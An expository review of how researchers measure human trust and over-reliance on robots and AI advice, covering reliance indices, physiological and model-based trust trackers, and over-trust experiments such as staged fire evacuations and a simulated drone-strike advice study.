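Suppose the woman sorts dishes into those that can go in the dishwasher and those that can't, and the robot then gives its opinion. It correctly disagrees with her about 20 dishes, and she changes her mind about 15, so her relative AI reliance is 75 per cent. It wrongly disagrees with her about ten others, and she keeps her own answer for four, so her relative self-reliance is 40 per cent. She accepts most of its corrections but also gives up six right answers. The switch fraction, an older measure, is the share of all disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's answer. Here it is 21 out of 30, or 70 per cent, which doesn't distinguish the 15 good switches from the six bad ones.

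When there are only two possible answers, these measures also fit into signal detection theory. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses only cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, and counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. The woman's hit rate is 75 per cent and her false-alarm rate is 60 per cent, which gives a d' of about 0.42, so she is only slightly better than Ana at telling when the robot is right.

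Both measures are necessary because an explanation can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw explanations based on features of the case, but they kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation.

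An over-trust index based only on disagreements leaves out cases where the robot confirms a person's mistake. For example, someone who thinks a cracked glass is safe to wash may go ahead more confidently if the robot agrees, and the glass still breaks. Research groups also label the same behavior differently. Raees and Papangelis describe a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues in which switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is "beneficial over-reliance", while Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance.

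The two-step procedure suits advice better than physical work. A researcher can ask people to point to an exit before a robot sets off, but can't easily interrupt a robot that is passing somebody a tray to get a first answer. When there are no first answers, *Beyond AI advice* uses a control group instead. Suppose that 40 per cent of people choose the south door when no robot is present, and 70 per cent choose it when a robot leads that way. The robot changed the choices of 30 per cent of people, out of the 60 per cent whose choices it could have changed, so the acceptance rate is one half. It counts as a hit rate if the south door is the right one and a false-alarm rate if it isn't. The method works only for groups, so it can't identify which people the robot persuaded.

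Reliance on a moving robot is also often a matter of degree. Lee and See treated reliance as switching a machine on or off, but admitted this was a simplification. For numerical judgements, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the AI's answer. If the woman thinks the rack will hold 10 more plates, the robot estimates 20 and she settles on 15, the weight is 0.5. A researcher could similarly score her distance from a robot arm as a fraction of the distance she keeps when the arm is switched off.

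### Different definitions, different verdicts

Researchers use different indices partly because they disagree about what appropriate trust is. Mehrotra and colleagues collected definitions from 65 papers published between 2012 and 2022. Sixteen used the term "calibrated trust", eight "appropriate reliance" and six "warranted trust", and several terms had more than one definition. About 40 per cent of the papers compared people's beliefs with what the system could do, about 26 per cent measured behaviour and about 20 per cent did both. The rest had no user study that measured appropriate trust.

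Some of the definitions would classify Ana and Ben differently. Suppose both say they expect the robot to be right 70 per cent of the time.

- If appropriate trust is a match between perceived and actual performance, both have it.
- If it is the share of cases in which a person uses correct output and rejects incorrect output, Ana scores 58 per cent and Ben 90.
- If a person should use a robot for the jobs it does better or more safely than they do, nobody can judge either of them without testing how well they do alone.
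- If trust is warranted only when the robot's trustworthiness causes it, the researcher has to make the robot better or worse and see whether their trust changes. Ana might expect 70 per cent of any machine and have been right about this one by luck.

Mehrotra and colleagues define appropriate trust as a belief that equals the agent's actual trustworthiness, and they treat behaviour separately. This definition fits the distinction between trust and reliance, but by it Ana's trust is appropriate even though she makes worse decisions than someone who follows the robot blindly. A study that reports her calibration should therefore also report her sensitivity.

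### When the robot's reliability is uncertain

Every index that compares trust with trustworthiness needs an estimate of the robot's reliability, which is often less certain than it looks. If a robot handles 80 of 100 test glasses safely, its long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 87 per cent. An owner who expects 85 per cent might be 14 points too optimistic or 2 points too pessimistic, so a tolerance band of 6 or 8 points is too narrow for a test of that size. A researcher would need to test the robot on nearly 700 glasses to narrow the range to 3 points either side.

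Even a precise reliability figure applies only to conditions like those of the test. Results from a laboratory that used sturdy tumblers in good light show little about how the robot would handle thin crystal in a dim kitchen. Researchers can script the robot's failures so that they know its reliability exactly. Seven of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used simulated AI systems, and the reviewers warn that people may not treat such systems as they would real ones.

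Researchers can calculate the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, and d' from those rates, without knowing the robot's success rate in advance. They only have to establish afterwards whether the robot was right in each case. This is an advantage in homes, where conditions change daily. The method doesn't help with a single dramatic failure, because a person who follows a robot that is right 99 per cent of the time may have followed it on one of the rare occasions when it was wrong. To infer over-trust from one wrong turn in an evacuation, a researcher has to show that the person had good reason to expect the robot to fail.

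Benk and Sokol raise a more basic objection, that calibration needs an agreed standard of success, and a better test of the robot would not answer it. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but the decision went badly because distance wasn't the only thing that mattered. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked somebody with more experience. An index that records only whether people accept or reject advice leaves these options out.

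Decision theorists call a problem a small world if someone can list its possible states, outcomes and goals, and a large world otherwise. Benk and Sokol accept trust calibration for small worlds but object to using it in large ones, and they argue that better mathematics isn't enough. A framework by Guo and colleagues judges reliance against the choices of an ideally rational decision-maker, but Benk and Sokol say it works only in small worlds because it assumes known values and a settled problem. The threshold of cost ÷ (benefit + cost) is also limited to small worlds.

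The threshold is useful for much of what a household robot does because these tasks are close enough to a small world. The robot's owner can say roughly what a broken glass was worth to her, for example. She would find it harder to put numbers on the harm and benefit of letting the robot do all the washing-up when she had hoped her son would learn to help, and her view of what the chore is for may change after a year with the robot.

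## Can trust be tracked while the interaction is under way?

A rating at the end of a session shows a person's final level of trust but not how it changed. Two owners might both give their robots 70 out of 100 after a month, even though one started at 90 and has been losing confidence since the robot began dropping cutlery, while the other started at 40 and trusts the robot more every week. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call measuring trust this way a "snapshot" view and criticize most earlier research for adopting it. Repeated questionnaires, like those Naderi and colleagues used, show more of how trust changes, but people have to stop working to answer them.

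If a robot could estimate trust continuously, it could act on the estimate. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, built robots that try to restore good teamwork when a human supervisor loses trust in them, and tested the approach on drones, wheeled robots and autonomous cars. A robot could also respond to too much trust, for example by warning the woman in the kitchen as she hands over the first wine glass.

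Such a warning requires estimates of both the robot's reliability and her trust. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026), the scenario with an unreliable robot produced the highest trust, 73.2, although only 33.4 per cent of tasks succeeded. The scenario with the lowest trust, 38.2, had the highest productivity. The people in these teams were simulated, so the figures don't show how often trust fails to match performance in real teams.

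### What the sensors record

Researchers have looked for trust in several bodily signals.

| Signal | What it records | How fast it responds | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | How easily a weak current passes through the skin, which depends on sweat | Seconds | Excitement, fear, mental effort |
| Heart rate and its variability | The timing of heartbeats | Tens of seconds | Stress, workload, movement |
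| Gaze | Where a person looks and for how long | At once | Interest, difficulty, the demands of the task |
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp | Fractions of a second | Surprise, attention, noticing an error |
| Near-infrared imaging | Oxygen levels near the surface of the brain | Seconds | Mental effort, working out what others intend |
| Oxytocin | The amount of a hormone in saliva or blood | Minutes | Bonding, uncertainty, perceived threat |

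None of these signals is specific to trust. *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) describes a system that records skin conductance, blink rate and face temperature while people steer a robot arm. It uses the same recordings to calculate indices of mental workload and trust, though the trust index also includes how well the task went. If an operator starts to sweat, the experimenter needs other evidence to tell whether the operator is working harder or trusting the arm less.

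Some researchers don't treat skin conductance as a direct measure of trust. *SRL Proxemics* (2026), a study of extra robotic limbs that move close to the body, measured arousal with skin conductance and trust with Jian's questionnaire. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) notes that other researchers have inferred comfort and trust from low skin conductance, but treats such signals only as indirect indicators that may correlate with trust.

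Gaze is more clearly connected with trust, because people tend to watch a machine they doubt. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by de Visser and colleagues, in which drivers spent longer watching an automated parking system that they said they trusted less. In a study by Tenhundfeld and colleagues with a self-driving golf cart, heart rate, behaviour and questionnaires showed little agreement. Stites and colleagues suggest that heart rate may have been a poorer guide to trust because it changes slowly and reflects stress and workload in general. But even gaze is ambiguous in a kitchen, where the woman may watch the robot's gripper because she doubts it or because she is waiting to take a plate from it.

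### Oxytocin and the faulty Pepper

The fullest attempt to combine these measures is *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Robotics*. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Half met an expressive version that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh", while the rest met one that worked from the same script but stayed motionless. A hidden operator controlled both versions.

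In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each man went through three rounds with the robot Pepper. Each round began with four minutes of small talk about a subject such as travel or music. The man then chose which of three items would be most useful if he were stranded on a desert island, and Pepper argued for one he hadn't chosen. Finally, he ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's critique and could change his ranking. Pepper reasoned soundly in the first two rounds. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices illogically and asked the man to repeat himself.

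The researchers recorded activity at the front of the brain with a near-infrared sensor on the forehead and took saliva samples three times to measure oxytocin. The men answered questions about trust after each round. The researchers also used video to count how often the men changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion.

Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports that Pepper's influence score fell from 0.25 when the robot was reliable to 0.10 after it made errors. Reported trust also fell with both versions of the robot. The men had good reason to discount advice from a robot that argued illogically, so this drop was not a failure of calibration.

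Accounts of the study differ on whether the expressive robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in that robot fell faster and more dramatically. But four of the researchers write in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) that errors damaged both trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors.

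Oxytocin rose when the robot made errors, which was surprising because the hormone plays a role in social bonding and one might expect it to fall when a partner disappoints. Among the men with the expressive robot, those with more oxytocin trusted Pepper less and took its advice less often. In exploratory analyses, closer coordination between two regions at the front of the brain predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which predicted less influence by the robot. This chain of associations appeared only with the expressive robot.

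A tracker based on oxytocin's popular reputation as a bonding hormone would have shown trust growing just as it was collapsing. Topoglu and colleagues think the hormone may make people more alert to broken social norms, rather than reliably making them bond.

A trial published a few weeks later found that oxytocin can raise trust, but this need not contradict the Pepper study. According to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, researchers gave oxytocin or a placebo to 359 men with a low disposition to trust, and those who received the hormone entrusted about 15 per cent more money to a stranger. That trial tested the effect of giving men oxytocin, while the Pepper study measured oxytocin that the men's own bodies had produced. A hormone can raise trust in some people and still be a poor measure of it if the body also releases it for other reasons.

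The Pepper result needs testing on other people and robots. All the participants were young men, and the errors were social blunders in conversation, not physical failures. The errors always came in the third round, so tiredness or the length of the session might also have affected the hormone. Topoglu and colleagues report further analyses with a varied order, which gave only "small, directionally consistent support". Three saliva samples per session were also too few to show when a man stopped trusting the robot.

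Brain activity is no easier to interpret. In the dissertation *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (Topoglu, 2026), activity at the front of the brain rose when an animated robot made errors in conversation. During shared mental tasks, it rose when the robot performed well. Topoglu attributes the first rise to people watching for mistakes and the second to their absorption in the task. A tracker that treated higher activity as a sign of distrust would therefore be wrong in the second case.

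### Brain responses to a machine's mistakes

EEG is fast enough to catch a person's reaction to a single event, so Stites and colleagues used it to look for a brain response that tracks trust in an algorithm. Their 24 participants, all employees of Sandia National Laboratories, first did a standard flanker task, in which they saw a row of five letters and pressed one button if the middle letter was S and another if it was H. HHSHH is harder than SSSSS because the outer letters distract from the middle one.

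They then watched what they were told was a machine learning algorithm do a similar task. A letter appeared in white, followed by the algorithm's answer in yellow. The algorithm was right 60 per cent of the time in two blocks of 160 trials and 90 per cent of the time in two others. After each block, people rated their trust in the algorithm from 1 to 5.

People trusted the 90 per cent algorithm more, and their brain activity showed clear responses to its mistakes. One response, a little over a fifth of a second after a wrong answer, did not differ significantly between the two levels of reliability. A later one, after half a second or more, was larger when the more reliable algorithm made the mistake. Stites and colleagues compare the later response with a well-known response to rare, task-relevant events, which suggests that it reflects surprise.

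The brain responses hardly matched people's trust ratings, although surprise has some connection with trust, because people are surprised when a machine they expected to succeed fails. Three brain responses were each correlated with trust in four blocks, and only one of the 12 correlations was significant. In one of the 60 per cent blocks, people with a smaller late response reported more trust (r = −0.49). The published p-value of 0.032 appears to be corrected for only two comparisons, and correcting for all 12 would raise it to about 0.19. An earlier flanker study by de Visser and colleagues found the opposite, that people with more trust had a larger response to errors, but it measured a different brain response.

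Even a dependable link would be hard to use in a home. EEG is noisy, so researchers average a person's responses over many similar events. The 90 per cent algorithm made 16 mistakes within minutes in each block. A kitchen robot would also have to make many mistakes before its owner's EEG gave a usable average. The participants had nothing to lose from the algorithm's mistakes and never had to decide whether to rely on it.

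### Movement as a sign of trust

A robot that works with people already needs to follow their movements, so movement would be a convenient signal of trust. In *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who move in step with a robot also trust it. Twenty-two members of the public each searched a large room with two small rovers. They scanned codes that stood for gas pipes, and had to call a rover to help inspect some of the damaged ones. For half of the participants, the rovers stopped responding between the third and sixth minutes.

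Ultrasound beacons on a hard hat and on the rovers recorded the positions of the person and the rovers. The researchers calculated the cross-approximate entropy between the person's speed and each rover's speed. This measures how irregular the relation between two series is, so it is low when the person and rover speed up and slow down in similar patterns, and higher when they don't. The analysis covered periods when a rover was within two metres of the person.

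People whose rovers had stopped responding ended with an average trust rating of 60.5 per cent, compared with 81.1 per cent for the others. Within the interrupted group, those who fell further out of step with the blue rover also lost more trust (r = −0.65, p = 0.04). The correlation for the red rover was weaker and not significant (r = −0.42, p = 0.23). Most people had worked more with the blue rover, which could explain the difference. In the group without an interruption, neither correlation was significant.

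The significant correlation comes from about ten people, so the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to −0.9. Webb and colleagues measured trust only before and after the search, and they asked about the robots in general rather than about each one. The study therefore can't show that synchrony rises and falls with trust from minute to minute. Experimenters drove the rovers by remote control, so some of the change in synchrony may have come from the drivers.

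Campagna and colleagues collected preferences much more often. In their experiment, 14 people held a beaker while a robot arm poured from another. The researchers told them that the chemicals were dangerous, but the beakers contained coarse salt. Each person did this 16 times, with changes in the arm's speed, its distance from the body and the height from which it poured. After every pour but the first, the person chose whether the latest movement or their favourite so far better promoted trust. This gave 15 choices per person, or 210 in all.

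The program tried to predict these choices from six measures:

- how quickly the person started to move after the robot did
- how much attention the person paid to the task, judged from the position of the head
- how far the person's head moved from its starting point
- how closely the speed of the person's hand matched the robot's
- how smoothly the robot moved
- how gently its path curved.

The best version combined three standard classifiers and was right 84.07 per cent of the time. Because 210 examples are few for machine learning, the researchers generated another 630 artificial ones and gave each the majority label of its five nearest real neighbours. They then repeatedly trained the program on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth. The paper describes adding the artificial examples before this step, so they may also have been among the test cases. If they were,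 the program was partly predicting labels that the researchers had produced by a simple rule, which would make the task easier and could have raised the accuracy figure.

The paper also does not describe keeping each person's data entirely within either the training set or the test set. The program may therefore have been tested on people whose other choices it had been trained on, and it might do worse with someone new. Participants also differed in how their behaviour related to their preferences and trust. For one participant, paying more attention to the task went with preferring the new movement, while for another, less attention went with higher trust. A tracker that applied the average pattern to everyone would be wrong about one of them.

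### Updating an estimate after every success and failure

Guo and Yang's tracker needs no sensors on the body. It estimates trust from the robot's record of successes and failures, on the assumption that people have watched that record build up. Trust is a number between 0 and 1, and the model represents it by a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value in that range is. Two numbers, α and β, set the shape of the curve. Good experiences add to α and bad ones add to β. The best single estimate is the mean,

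estimated trust = α ÷ (α + β).

The model adds a fixed amount, w(s), to α after each success and another, w(f), to β after each failure. For most people w(f) is larger, because a failure usually affects trust more than a success does. Guo and Yang illustrate this with w(s) = 20 and w(f) = 50. Suppose the woman in the kitchen has these weights and begins with α = 60 and β = 40. The robot puts away two glasses safely and breaks the third.

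| Event | α | β | Estimated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60 |
| First glass safe | 80 | 40 | 80 ÷ 120 = 0.67 |
| Second glass safe | 100 | 40 | 100 ÷ 140 = 0.71 |
| Third glass broken | 100 | 90 | 100 ÷ 190 = 0.53 |

One broken glass more than cancels the gain from two safe ones. Later failures lower trust less, because α and β have grown. If α were 1,000 and β were 400, her trust would again be 0.71, but a broken glass would lower it only to 0.69.

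With a robot of constant reliability r, the estimate eventually settles at

r·w(s) ÷ [r·w(s) + (1 − r)·w(f)].

If the robot handles 80 per cent of glasses safely, this gives 16 ÷ (16 + 10), or about 0.62. If her trust is a forecast of the robot's success rate, she will underestimate the robot by 18 points however long she owns it. A person who weights successes and failures equally would settle at 0.80. Someone with her two weights reversed, who gives failures less weight than successes, would settle at 0.91 and remain over-trusting. On this model, experience alone corrects a person's trust only if successes and failures carry equal weight.

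The model estimates four numbers for each person: the starting values of α and β and the two weights. It begins with the values that fitted earlier users and adjusts them whenever the new person gives a trust rating. Guo and Yang tested it on existing data from 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each trial. They predicted each person's ratings from the other 38 people's data, the drones' record, and that person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that.

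The typical error was 0.072, or about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.101 for an older statistical model and 0.139 for OPTIMo, which Xu and Dudek published in 2015. OPTIMo treats trust as a hidden state and normally infers it from both the robot's performance and the person's behaviour, such as how often the person takes over. Guo and Yang removed the behavioural information so that all three models would use the same data, which means the comparison was not a full test of OPTIMo.

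The tracker still needs people to rate their trust from time to time. Its error was 0.059 when they did so on every second trial and 0.085 when they did so on every twenty-fifth. It also worked better for some people than for others. Most people's trust changed roughly as the model predicted, but some people's ratings swung up and down, and four people reported hardly any trust whatever the drones did. The model also assumes that the robot's ability stays constant and that everyone learns immediately whether it succeeded. These assumptions may not hold for a home robot, since a software update can change its ability and nobody may notice right away that it chipped a glass at the back of a cupboard.

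That last assumption matters most for over-trust. Between ratings, Guo and Yang's model receives no information about the person. If the woman has her back turned when the robot breaks a glass, the model will lower its estimate of her trust, even though she has noticed nothing and is about to hand over the next glass. A robot that relied on this estimate would fail to warn her when she most needed it. OPTIMo's use of behaviour could help, because a person who never takes over after a failure may not have seen it. Other people's opinions can also change her trust. *TIP* (2023) extends this kind of tracking to teams of several people and robots, drawing on methods that online markets use to share a seller's reputation with new buyers.

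### Do trackers only reproduce questionnaires?

Researchers often justify trackers by pointing to the faults of questionnaires, but they mostly train or test the trackers on people's own reports of trust. Guo and Yang, Campagna and colleagues, and Webb and colleagues all used such reports. If people misreport their trust, a tracker that predicts their answers perfectly will be wrong in the same way.

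Developers can reasonably reply that a tracker that only reproduced questionnaire answers would still be useful when people can't stop to fill in a form. It could even be more accurate than a single answer, because a model fitted to many ratings can filter out much of the noise. If a woman's trust stays at 70 but her ratings scatter around it by about 10 points, the average of 25 ratings will typically be only about 2 points off. But if she adds 10 points to every rating out of politeness, the model will estimate 80, and more ratings won't correct the error.

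To detect that kind of error, researchers have to test trackers against something other than ratings. They could make a robot less reliable partway through a session and check whether the tracker predicts the woman's next decision to hand over a glass better than her last rating does. The tracker should have learned only from other people's data and any ratings she has given it. Behaviour has causes besides trust, so this test isn't perfect either. In the Pepper study, reported trust predicted how far men followed the expressive robot's advice, but not how far they followed the motionless one's.

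## Do people follow robots they have seen fail?

The best-known experiment on over-trust in robots, a staged fire at Georgia Tech, suggests that people don't learn from every mistake they see a robot make. A household robot may therefore need to warn its owner about its weaknesses.

### A staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested 26 people in their main experiment. They paid each person $10 and did not mention an emergency. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, steered by a hidden researcher, led each person to a conference room to fill in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. It took an efficient route with 13 people and a roundabout one with the other 13. On the roundabout route, it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the right one, according to the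 World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016).

While each volunteer sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up and pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The other way out was the way they had come in, through a door with an exit sign.

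All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it blunder a few minutes earlier.

The researchers then tried worse robots on 16 more people. In some sessions the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In six others it pointed into a dark room with no visible exit, and most of those six people still didn't leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three used the marked exit. Everybody in the main experiment followed the robot, so only 11 of the 16 people in the later tests did. The overall figure of 88 per cent therefore combines results for a robot that was only slow with results for robots that had broken down or pointed into a dark room.

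The groups were also small. If 13 out of 13 people follow a robot after seeing it fail, the true share could still be as low as about 75 per cent. Because everyone in both groups followed the robot, the experiment cannot show whether its mistakes lowered anyone's trust. If people follow whenever their trust is above some threshold, the detour could have lowered their trust a good deal without changing their decisions.

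Another evacuation robot was much less persuasive. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, knew of only one other group that had tested a physical robot on people in an evacuation. About 12 per cent of the people followed that group's robot. Wagner, who worked on the Georgia Tech study, doesn't explain the difference.

### When people did stop trusting the robot

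A year before the staged fire, three of the same researchers had found that people do trust a robot less after it fails. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) asked online workers to find the only exit from a virtual office building before time ran out. The workers moved through the building in first person, using the arrow keys. They played two rounds, each in a different maze, and chose before each round whether to have a robot guide. Some got a fast robot, while others got one that was slow or never reached the exit.

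When the robot had performed badly, 53 per cent of people reported less trust in it, compared with 50 per cent in the version with a simulated emergency. Whether people said they trusted the robot correlated strongly with whether they chose to use it (0.745, where 1 is a perfect match).

The results may differ because one danger was on a screen and the other was in the corridor, but the two experiments also presented the choice differently. In the maze, people answered a prompt about whether they wanted the robot, which gave them a quiet moment to think about its record. In the corridor, people got no such prompt, and the robot was already pointing while an alarm rang.

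Some later online tests suggest that the timing of a robot's message strongly affects whether people trust it after a mistake. Wagner's undated slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, describe a virtual office evacuation in which a robot took a roundabout route, then tried to regain people's trust by apologising, promising to do better or saying that its exit was closer. In one comparison, about 23 per cent of people trusted the robot when the message came early and about 70 per cent when it came late, although the robot had made the same mistake in both cases. A researcher who wants to know whether people have learned from a failure therefore has to control what the robot says just before they decide.

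### Towards the flames

Nothing in the Georgia Tech corridor showed that the robot's exit was the wrong one. A 2026 study from the University of California, Merced, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, made the danger obvious. The fullest press account of it is Hong (2026), a Korean news report titled *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*.

About 300 students entered a detailed virtual copy of a real laboratory, where a robot guide lost its way twice and admitted its mistake both times. The students then faced a simulated fire or shooting. In the fire, a device around the neck gave off the smell of smoke while a heater blew hot air at them. In the shooting, they heard recorded screams and breaking glass. When the emergency began, the robot told the students to follow it.

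Fifty-nine per cent of the students followed a robot past a safe exit or hiding place and towards the flames or gunfire. The share was 69 per cent for a humanoid robot and 49 per cent for a non-humanoid one. If the two groups were about equal in size and each student was counted once, the true difference is probably between 9 and 31 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Students who liked robots were also more likely to follow one.

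When the robot lost power and stopped giving directions, every student fled to safety or hid. If these students were a separate group, they provide the comparison that the Georgia Tech experiment lacked, since none of them headed for the fire without directions, while 59 per cent of students did when a robot led them. Hong doesn't make clear whether they were a separate group. If the power failed after students had followed the robot, they may have changed their minds because they were close to the flames.

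The experiment shows little about how much the robot's flaws mattered, although the headline of the Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) stresses them. Neither account mentions a comparison group whose robot had kept to the route, so the two mistakes could have cut the share of followers from, say, 90 per cent to 59, or made no difference. The accounts also describe only a robot that led towards danger, so they give no hit rate from which to calculate the students' sensitivity.

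Even so, 41 per cent of the students refused to follow, compared with none of the 26 people in the main Georgia Tech experiment. The students could see or hear where the robot was taking them, which suggests that visible danger deters people from following a robot more than its past failures do.

The Merced researchers think the students followed the robot because of stress, which they believe narrows people's attention and strengthens the urge to rely on others. That urge becomes dangerous when people treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. But *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites work by Kuligowski showing that panic is rare in evacuations, and that people tend to form crowds and follow them calmly. On this view, the students treated the robot much as they would have treated anyone who seemed to know the way.

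### A robot that guesses

People have little time to think in a fire or under gunfire. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) let participants take as long as they liked and found that they still deferred to a robot whose advice was worthless.

The task simulated a drone mission over 12 places. At each place, a participant saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, marked with a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

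The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. It processed no images, and it disagreed with half of each person's first answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 adults, online |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
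| Changed their answer when it agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Went against their first answer in the decision to fire or withdraw, after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were right, after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Most first answers were right, so most of the robot's objections were wrong, and people who gave in to them became less accurate. After a disagreement, students in the first experiment did little better than chance, and the online participants did worse.

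People were selective about when they gave way. Those who kept their answer had initially been more confident in it (about 66 out of 100) than those who changed it (about 49). Participants were also more likely to change answers that were wrong, and less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

The robot's form made little difference. In the first experiment, half of the students sat two metres from a life-sized humanoid with a moving face and hands, and the others saw the same robot projected on a screen. The two versions changed people's minds equally often. The second experiment compared three virtual robots. People changed their answer in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9 per cent with a box-like machine that talked in the same way, and 65.1 per cent with a machine that gave its verdicts as text. Holbrook and colleagues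 suggest that people judge whether an agent suits its task, and a plain machine looks suitable for classifying images. That could help explain why a human shape added 20 points in the Merced evacuation but at most about three here.

The robot's advice was random, so any trust these participants placed in it was too much. But they never saw it fail, because nobody told them which answers were right. They could judge the robot only by how often it disagreed with them.

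Holbrook and colleagues argue that people might have inferred from this that the robot was faulty, but even an alert participant had weak grounds for suspicion. A robot that is right 90 per cent of the time and a person who is right 72 per cent of the time will disagree on about a third of the trials, or four out of 12, if their errors are independent. The random robot disagreed on six, and the 90 per cent robot would disagree at least that often in about one session in six. The experiment therefore shows how readily people trust a robot they know little about, but it does not show whether they would go on trusting it after seeing it make mistakes.

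### Other reasons to follow

The experiments vary in how well they rule out causes of following other than over-trust.

One reason people may follow a robot they have seen fail is that they defer to the experimenter. Someone who meets a robot in a university study may assume that the researchers want it obeyed. A reader who commented on Schneier (2016), *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, suggested that the Georgia Tech robot stood in for the person who had told people to follow it. Schneier reports that the researchers instead thought the robot itself may have become an "authority figure" under time pressure.

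Experimenters can separate these two ideas by telling people that they do not vouch for the robot. The Georgia Tech team came close when it told some people that the robot had broken down, and the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that people still followed its instructions. A researcher could test the robot's own authority by replacing it with something else. Schneier, who writes about security, wanted to know whether people would trust the robot more or less than a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicky student. If as many people followed the student as the robot, the result would have little to do with robots.

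The best way to limit the experimenter's influence is to keep the experimenter out of sight. Wagner's slides describe a study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. The students had recently received security warnings and did not know they were in an experiment. When the robot had an excuse for coming in, 80 per cent opened the door. In later interviews, 15 people said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. Nobody had asked them to cooperate with the robot, so obedience to a researcher can't explain what they did. But they hadn't seen the robot fail, so the study doesn't show whether people would be as willing to help one that had.

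Holbrook and colleagues tried to use ratings to rule out deference. Participants who judged the robot more intelligent changed their answers more often, and the online participants rated it better at the task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 out of 5). Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people were responding, at least in part, to the robot's perceived competence. This evidence is weaker because participants gave the ratings after the mission, when someone who had given in to the robot six times might well decide that it must have been clever.

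People may also follow the robot because they don't believe they are in danger. According to Wagner's slides, the volunteers at Georgia Tech rated the emergency low for realism, though their ratings of confusion changed noticeably. Someone who thinks the smoke comes from a machine sees no risk in following the robot. Researchers can ask people immediately afterwards whether they believed the emergency was real and analyse those who did separately, but in a study of 26 people that leaves very few.

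The Merced students fled when the robot lost power, which is better evidence that they took the danger seriously. It isn't conclusive, because people in a headset know they can't be burned. The students may have been playing along, following the robot while it ran and escaping once it stopped because the situation seemed to call for it.

A more serious problem for the Georgia Tech result is that few of the volunteers noticed the exit sign. They knew the door they had come in by, and Wagner's slides cite evidence that people in real evacuations tend to leave the way they entered. But the smoke was in the hallway that led to that door, and walking away from smoke is sensible. A control group with the alarm and smoke but no robot would have shown how many people choose the back of the building on their own. If half of them did, the robot would have changed far fewer decisions than the 26 out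 of 26 result suggests.

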